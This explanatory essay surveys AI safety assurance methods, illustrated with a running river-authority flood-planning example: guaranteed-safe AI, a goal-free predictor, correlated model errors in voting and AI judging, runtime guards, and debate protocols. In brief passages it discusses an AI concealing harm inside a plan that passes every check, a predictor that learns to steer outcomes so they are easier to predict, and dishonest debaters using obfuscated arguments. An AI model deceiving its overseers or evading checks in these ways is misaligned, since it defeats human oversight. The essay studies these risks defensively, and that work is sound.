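Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land. He adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed measurements of the world's starting state, which nobody has for most of the dangers that matter.

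Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be right without being exact. For example, it might only put the temperature below 50 degrees. The authority could similarly assume that the inflow stays below a stated maximum and that soil moisture lies within a range, so it would need neither an exact forecast nor a complete survey of the valley.

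This answers the demand for exactness, but somebody still has to show that the model's error never exceeds the stated maximum. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation replaced the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot still learned to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. A simple model can be useful without such a guarantee, but a safety proof needs a model whose errors stay within known limits.

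The two sides also disagree about viruses. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a simulation of the whole body. Ammann would ask instead whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone, although the same test would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests the even simpler rule that a DNA-making machine should produce only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. Both proposals make the proof easier by narrowing the question, but Omohundro's leaves the board to judge the biology.

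Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee may be enough when a safe backup exists. An AI could set the reservoir's releases as long as a verifier confirms, at every step, that switching to the cautious fixed schedule after the next two steps would still prevent an overflow. The proof about the AI's choices then needs to cover only a few hours. This is a strong reply for systems with such a backup, but the backup itself needs a much longer guarantee.

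Critics also worry that a very capable AI could hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that no other plan would meet the specification. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, so it would convey at most one bit of information. But thousands of release schedules would keep the town dry, so the authority would have to ask for a unique one, such as the cheapest safe schedule, with a rule for breaking ties.

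Ammann limits the approach to subjects that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos. She suggests power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and anything that depends on how particular individuals behave. A river authority is a borderline case because it understands its dam very well, but rainfall is chaotic, so the proof would have to treat it as a range.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but thinks modelling and specification are harder. AI has since become much better at proofs, which makes his distinction between proving and modelling more important. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with modelling too, but the authority's hydrologists would still have to decide which storms belong in *C*.

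### Has the problem only been moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he likes formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

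Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If the authority writes down its maximum inflow, the farmers' union can hire a hydrologist to dispute the number, which would be harder if the assumption were buried in a trained network. But Ammann in effect accepts much of the objection, because the difficult question of whether the model matches the world remains, even if outsiders can examine it more easily. Threat modelling would help to answer it, since a list of what could go wrong is also a list of what the model should include.

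The 2024 paper replies more boldly that a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible, because an AI could cause a catastrophe through a complicated plan only if it could reliably predict the plan's effects. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody could audit.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks verification tools are far from able to handle the billions of numbers inside a modern AI model. Ammann largely agrees, and the framework checks only what the AI proposes to do.

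In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of much more general AI to argue that it is important. This objection matters little for a dam, but considerably for hopes of making general-purpose AI safe this way. He also writes that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", but monitoring is still useful because the proof rules out mistakes in the policy, while the monitor looks for mistakes in the model.

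He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a paper less than a year old. The certificates and monitors of 2026 are real progress on small systems, but ARIA cancelled the stage of its programme that might have produced a large demonstration.

### A theorem about safe and trusted systems

Some limits would remain even with a perfect world model. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot match people on every task. The result depends on strict definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe and may use that assumption in their own proofs. It counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving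 each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts ideas from Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In its simplest form, it concerns an AI system that judges whether computer programs always finish. Someone writes a program that queries the system about the program itself. The program runs forever if the system answers "it always finishes", and stops at once if the system gives any other answer or none.

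A safe system can't answer that the program always finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore finishes. Anyone who trusts the system can use this reasoning to prove that the program always finishes, but the system can never give that answer. People who didn't trust the system couldn't complete the proof either, because they would have to allow for it making a mistake.

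Developers could train a new system to handle this program, but someone could then write another program about the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also relax the definition of safety for systems that give probabilities, so that the probabilities only have to be right to within 25 percentage points. Even so, the system must decline to answer about at least one program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

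These definitions leave out most of what a river authority means by safety. A system that declined every question would count as safe, and so would one that correctly explained how to sabotage the dam. The strict version also doesn't allow for a tolerable error rate such as *ε*. The theorem proves that unsolvable cases exist, not that they are common, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that questions about the system itself may become more common as systems become more general.

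The authority would lose little. Its verifier already rejects any policy without a proof, and engineers can deal with those cases another way.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, who co-wrote the framework, has also been working on an AI whose own risk estimates people could trust. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this "Scientist AI", a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and isn't meant to have goals of its own.

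The design starts with the training data. Most AI models learn by imitating text, and the paper argues that they may pick up human drives along with human language. The Predictor's data would separate facts from claims. If a farmer writes that an embankment leaks, the data would record as fact only that the farmer made the claim. The Predictor would then use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the embankment leaks.

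Training then moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would derive from a fixed set of data. Developers must never reward it for what happens after they release its predictions. A predictor rewarded for how accurate its river forecasts turned out to be might learn to favour forecasts that make operators keep the river steady, because a steady river is easier to predict.

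Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. The increase is measured in the logarithm of the odds, so a threshold of 0.7 would block answers that roughly double the odds of harm or more.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount even behind the guardrail:

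chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ enrichment factor × initial share

Some proportion of the randomly initialised Predictors at each distance from the training target is dangerous, and the initial share is the largest such proportion at any distance. The enrichment factor is the most by which training can multiply this proportion at any distance. If the initial share were one in a billion and the factor were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

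The theorem assumes that a finite enrichment factor exists, and the rest of the proof is a few lines of algebra. Its practical value depends on the enrichment factor and the initial share of dangerous Predictors both being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that the initial share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, harm requires a chatbot's guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and one consistent blind spot could cause many of those mistakes together. They argue that the enrichment factor is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Researchers could disprove these claims by finding many dangerous Predictors,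 but failing to find them would not prove the claims.

The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse by people, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. It measures harm by what the data support, so neither the Predictor nor the credal set would account for a landslide risk that appears nowhere in the data. The paper gives requirements for the system but reports no experiments with a working one.

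The two approaches treat disagreement between models differently. The Predictor weights the possibilities by the evidence and combines them into one probability. If it gave the three flood models equal weight, its estimate for policy A would be their average risk, which is within the 1% limit. Policy A fails the credal guarantee because its risk exceeds the limit under the worst model. An advantage of the Predictor is that people can describe harms in ordinary language, including harms that nobody knows how to write as equations.

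Withholding an answer is also not always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is the cautious choice and accept that situations where it is not need a separate analysis. For example, an authority that received no release schedule during a storm would need its own backup policy.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. At the reservoir, the Predictor could suggest hazards missing from the hydrologists' models, and the verifier could then check the release policy against those hazards as well.

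## Do many fallible models make a reliable system?

Verifiers cannot certify most of what goes into a flood plan, because nobody can fully specify what makes such a plan good. For those parts, the river authority has to hope that several fallible components are more reliable together than any one alone. Whether they are depends on how the authority combines them and how often they make the same mistake.

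### Chains of steps

Suppose an AI system prepares a flood plan in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 63% of plans therefore contain at least one mistake. Catching and correcting nine in ten mistakes after each step would cut the error rate to 0.1% per step and raise the chance of a flawless plan to 90%. Proved components joined by contracts do not accumulate errors in this way as long as their assumptions hold.

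The calculation counts a misspelt street name as being as bad as a misplaced embankment, so it overstates the danger for plans that can tolerate small errors. It also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across plans. If they were concentrated instead, one plan in a hundred might be wrong at every step while the other 99 were flawless. Mistakes that occur together therefore spoil fewer plans when models work in a chain, but they make a vote among models less reliable.

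### Voting

After a flood, three models decide whether each farmer's claim falls inside the flooded area. Each model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that the authority's map is out of date for 5% of the claims, and all three models get those wrong. Each model still errs on 10% of claims overall, so its error rate *a* on the other claims must satisfy

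0.05 + 0.95 × *a* = 0.10, which gives *a* ≈ 0.053

On those other claims the models err independently, and the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × *a*² × (1 − *a*) + *a*³ ≈ 0.008

Over all claims, the majority is therefore wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%. Adding voters removes the mistakes that models make separately, but it can't correct the map:

| Number of models | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, 5% shared failures |
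|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. If the old map only lowered each model's accuracy to 60%, a large enough group would still get those claims right. For smaller groups, the paper converts *n* voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

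*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

Here *γ* (gamma) is the correlation between any two voters' mistakes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the old map example the correlation is about 0.47, so any number of models is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

The authority could also let a single critic's objection stop a plan. If three critics each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss only 0.1%. If instead the same 5% of faults escape all three, and their other misses are independent, slightly more than 5% get through. The rule also stops some sound plans, about 27% of them if each critic independently objects to 10%.

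### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can make a very long chain of steps reliable when the steps are suited to voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models' success rates had collapsed beyond five or six disks.

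The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, throwing away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. The run finished without a wrong move.

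If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, the right one wins a vote that requires a lead of *k* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9%, a lead of two gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long chains remain practical. If its steps were as easy to vote on, the 100-step flood plan would have a 99% chance of containing no errors with a lead of two.

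Societal decisions such as flood planning lack the structure of the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has a known strategy, which the researchers put in every prompt, and the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move. Each step has one correct answer, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers also knew all the answers beforehand, so they could measure error rates on a sample and choose how large a lead an answer needed to win the vote before the full run. An ordinary program could have solved the whole puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In flood planning, three good answers to "where should the embankment go?" may all differ, and nobody knows at the start how many steps the plan will take.

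Even this puzzle produced some correlated errors. In two trial runs on 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted answers mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

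The method fails on any step where the model usually prefers the wrong answer. If *p* falls to 40%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right answer to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, but a single such step left among a million would still ruin the result.

### An old test of independence

Decades ago, engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running a million tests on each of 27 versions written at two universities.

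In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the individual versions of the program were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had worked separately, so copying does not explain this. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The result shows that separate authorship is poor evidence of independent failures, but it covers only one program and doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

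Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Cost used to discourage people from writing many versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because AI has made code cheap to write.

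### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Different language models share much more than a specification, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

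Some wrong options are probably easier to mistake for the right one, so even unrelated models would sometimes agree on them. Shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong options more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. An authority that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

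Shared mistakes also make second opinions from other organisations less useful. The researchers simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it suggests that a rejected applicant might gain little by applying elsewhere.

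A system that picks one of several models' answers will be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. If they all fail on the same 5% of cases, the system can be right on at most 95%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models fail together, using 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%.

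Pairwise figures don't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all cases, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. The all-wrong rate could be zero, if all three models are right on a quarter of cases and each pair fails together on a different quarter while the third model is right. It could also be 25%, if all three models fail together on a quarter of cases and each fails alone on a different quarter.

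The format of the question also matters. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model when options were given, but there were 10 that no model answered correctly without them. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since at least one model in a large group will often pick the right option by luck. Flood plans come without options, so the open-ended result is more relevant. All these counts are small. A panel of AI models marked the open-ended science answers, and strict automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers in mathematics. Newer models may also solve problems that all of these models failed.

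The river authority can make the same measurement by giving all its models several hundred past cases with known answers and counting the cases that every model gets wrong. The count also needs a margin of error. With 17 such failures in 330 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

### When a vote loses to its best member

A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its most accurate member. Voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member on the harder test and 2 points less on the easier one.

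Related models can make voting less reliable when they share the same mistake. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. Voting improved on the best model by only 0.41 percentage points, because on some questions related models made the same mistake and outvoted the best model's correct answer.

Voting works better among models of similar quality. When Chen compared three such models with three answers from the single best model, the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The gain varied with how the data were divided, and a second test found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

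An authority can also choose models that differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together in a single file, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Answers with similar structure compress better together. Pairs whose answers compressed poorly together shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

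Tieman and Markou then picked groups of five models for this kind of variety. The groups' majority answers were wrong on 11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is real but modest, and the measure needs no marked test questions. They think the gain is modest partly because today's models offer little variety to choose from.

### AI judges and their relatives

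If the authority can't count votes because every plan is different, it can ask another model to mark the plans. That model may share the blind spots of the models it marks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the official answers (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

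Better models might simply resemble good judges, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

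Kim, Garg and colleagues describe how this can happen without loyalty or collusion. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, and marks a better model's right answer as wrong if it would have made a mistake there itself. It therefore overrates weak models that make similar mistakes and underrates strong ones. Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so upgrading every component at once may not solve the problem. The authority could have its engineers mark a sample of answers from each supplier and use the results to correct a judge's scores.

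### Do teams of agents do better than one?

Agents on a flood project would divide a long job among themselves instead of answering one question many times. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same tools and a comparable computing budget. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent for two of the four kinds of team.

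| Task | Single agent's success rate | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis improved because agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. In Minecraft, each move changes which moves are possible next. The teams invented separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe that any agent could see immediately, and used up their budget on messages.

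A program joined together the outputs of the agents that worked separately, without a vote, so those results aren't evidence against voting. The study also became known for reporting that separate agents "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. This factor estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

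Teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold comes from models released in 2025 and as few as 20 tasks per test, so it may not hold for current models. The tests also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, so an authority willing to spend five times as much on checking could get better results from a team than the tests suggest. For the flood plan, the study's results support dividing up separate work, such as surveys of different stretches of river, and keeping design choices that depend on each other with one agent.

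### Guards

Safety engineers can also use a component they don't trust by surrounding it with simpler ones they understand. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls these simpler components guards. A guard checks the AI's actions while the system runs and takes over when a check fails. In one example, AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

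At the reservoir, a guard of this kind could be a short program that enforces the release limits and can switch to the cautious fixed schedule. It needs only a limit, a reliable measurement and a safe fallback, and doesn't have to work out which schedule is best.

Nuclear plants use several such layers, an arrangement called defence in depth. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in when the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Engineers build the shutdown system to the highest standard, and the other two systems make disruptive shutdowns rare. At the reservoir, the AI model could set releases, the guard program could enforce the limits, and a spillway (a fixed overflow channel that needs no power or software) could carry away water if both failed.

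Multiplying the layers' failure rates can understate the risk that they fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of reasoning naive, because some situations are hard for every layer. Suppose the AI model gives a dangerous order on one day in a thousand, and the guard misses one such order in a thousand. Multiplying gives a joint failure on one day in a million. But if both read the same gauge, and it shows a dangerously low figure on one day in 10,000, they fail together at least that often, which is a hundred times the multiplied rate. A second gauge of a different type would help more than a second guard program.

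Guards work less well when a system must interpret a complicated scene. A self-driving car can check its planned path against a map of nearby people and vehicles, but AI has to produce that map, and the check can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from it. In 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. A simple emergency brake avoids some of these problems, but it covers only certain dangers and may stop the car abruptly when there is no danger.

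Sometimes the designer can change the task so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless bus its own track, which removes the need to recognise other traffic. A river authority that releases water into a channel where people walk would need AI to spot those people on camera. If it fenced off the channel, a switch on the fence's gate could detect most people going in.

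Even this may not help with general-purpose AI that does office work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for such work, and that the checker will often be another AI model. They want the checker to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. The studies of shared mistakes show that a model meeting both conditions is hard to find.

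### Matching the method to the decision

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, voters that are usually right on each kind of case, and mistakes that are not mostly shared. A guard needs a measurable limit and a safe fallback. The authority's decisions differ in which of these they offer:

| Decision | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a claim falls inside the flooded area | Voting among models of similar accuracy | An error in the map or records that all of them use |
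| How far to open the gates this hour | A guard | A faulty gauge, or a fallback that is unsafe in an extreme storm |
| Whether to pay for a purchase | A guard that enforces price and authority limits | A poor purchase within the limits |
| Which flood scheme to build | Neither for the whole plan, though guards can enforce the budget and critics can look for faults | Faults that every critic misses |
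| Whose land to leave unprotected | Neither | No answer that more models could reveal |

A unanimous vote by the AI models on the flood scheme would be weak evidence, since they may all favour the same conventional design. Rejecting every scheme is not safe either, because the town then keeps its present flood risk. The authority can get evidence from sources other than AI models, such as a scale model of the river or trial pits along the embankment. It can also build the scheme in stages, starting with a stretch that it could afford to remove.

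## Can people judge AI work that is too large to read?

The cost estimate for a flood scheme may run to a thousand lines, and the study behind it to a million calculations. No board member can read all of that, and an AI model's summary is only as reliable as the model. Debate is a proposal for judging such work by examining a small part of it. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only if the judge picks its side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. An authority could also hold such debates before making a decision.

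The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A complete case for a flood scheme branches into hundreds of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single branch, because each side attacks whatever it thinks its opponent can least defend. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a beginner can get a good idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

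### Halving a cost estimate

Suppose one AI system estimates that the farmland scheme will cost £38.2 million, within the £40 million budget. The estimate is the sum of 1,024 items. A second system, the critic, flags the total as too low. The first system must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. It gives £21.0 million for items 1 to 512 and £17.2 million for the rest. These add up to £38.2 million, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals is wrong too. The critic disputes the second half. The first system splits that half in two, the critic disputes one of the resulting quarters, and so on.

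After ten rounds, one item remains, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. It is a pumping station listed at £0.3 million. An engineer opens the supplier's quote, which is for £3.0 million. With that correction, the scheme costs £40.9 million and exceeds the budget. The engineer has checked ten additions and one quote instead of 1,024 quotes. A list of a million items would take 20 rounds.

A program could do the addition, but it can't tell whether a price is realistic. The debate directs the engineer to the price that matters. If the original estimate had been correct, every path the critic could choose would have ended at a correct item, and the critic would have lost.

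The method can miss two kinds of error. If the list leaves out compensation for farmers, halving the list will never reveal the omission, so the critic must also be allowed to dispute whether the list is complete. And if both systems rely on the same wrong price, neither will dispute it.

### What the theorems promise

In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can, in principle, settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Without the debate, the same judge looking at a single answer could settle only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes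 no mistake on the last small step of the debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. In their version, one debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a single step that it considers wrong. For a calculation with *s* simple yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ *s* + 3

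bits of the record. With 1,024 steps that is 13 bits, ten to learn which step the critic disputes and three to check it. This theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters.

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and an honest one might need far more of it to defend the truth than a dishonest one needs to attack it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that disadvantage for some problems. In its debate protocols, the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocols require the AI to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check if they had enough time.

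The 2023 paper allows for people who disagree with each other. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. It must predict what share of people would agree with that decision, say 75%. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first AI wins if about 75% of them agree. The result holds only if a small shift in people's answers changes the final conclusion by at most *K* times as much. The number of judgements is fixed, but it can be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol's constants give roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than practice requires, but a version with fewer judgements would need its own proof.

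*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols without a second debater, in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cost estimate, the critic could find the error by adding up each half, but in some arguments it can't locate the error. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest system divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. The dishonest system can then split whichever range the critic picks again.

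Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The problem is practical as well as mathematical, since such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. A flood study could have the same structure if it claimed that an embankment would survive each of a billion combinations of storm, tide and soil.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which system has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and its reward grows with the size of the error it exposes.

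If one of ten ranges contains a hidden flaw, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of being the flawed one. Whichever range the prover picks is probably free of factors, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover's reward is small. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most one point. A prover that relies on a flaw neither side can find therefore loses on average.

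The protocol can also reject true arguments. The prover has to know the answer to every part, and its argument must be stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

*ρ* × *ε*

where *ρ* (rho) measures how delicate the argument is. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% doubt about every step could be enough to overturn it. A flood estimate that combines many river gauges is likely to be stable, while a safety case that fails if any one of 100 joints leaks is not.

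The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but it can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. It is also practical only when the prover splits a claim into a few parts at a time, because each additional part multiplies the theorem's limit on the estimator's effort by more than eight. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

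### Experiments with human judges

In the first experiment, from the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. Experiments with text from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate did best when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

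Two later studies asked people for their answers before and after a debate and compared debate with a single AI adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of whom held mainstream views on the disease and half of whom were sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked about unfamiliar technologies. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both studies.

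| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but judges in the second were still not much more accurate than guessing. In the first, debate helped mainly by misleading fewer people. Among judges who started with the right answer, 12% to 20% abandoned it after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% after hearing a single adviser. However, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A river authority's usual adviser should be right more often than that, so the comparison overstates what the authority would gain from debate.

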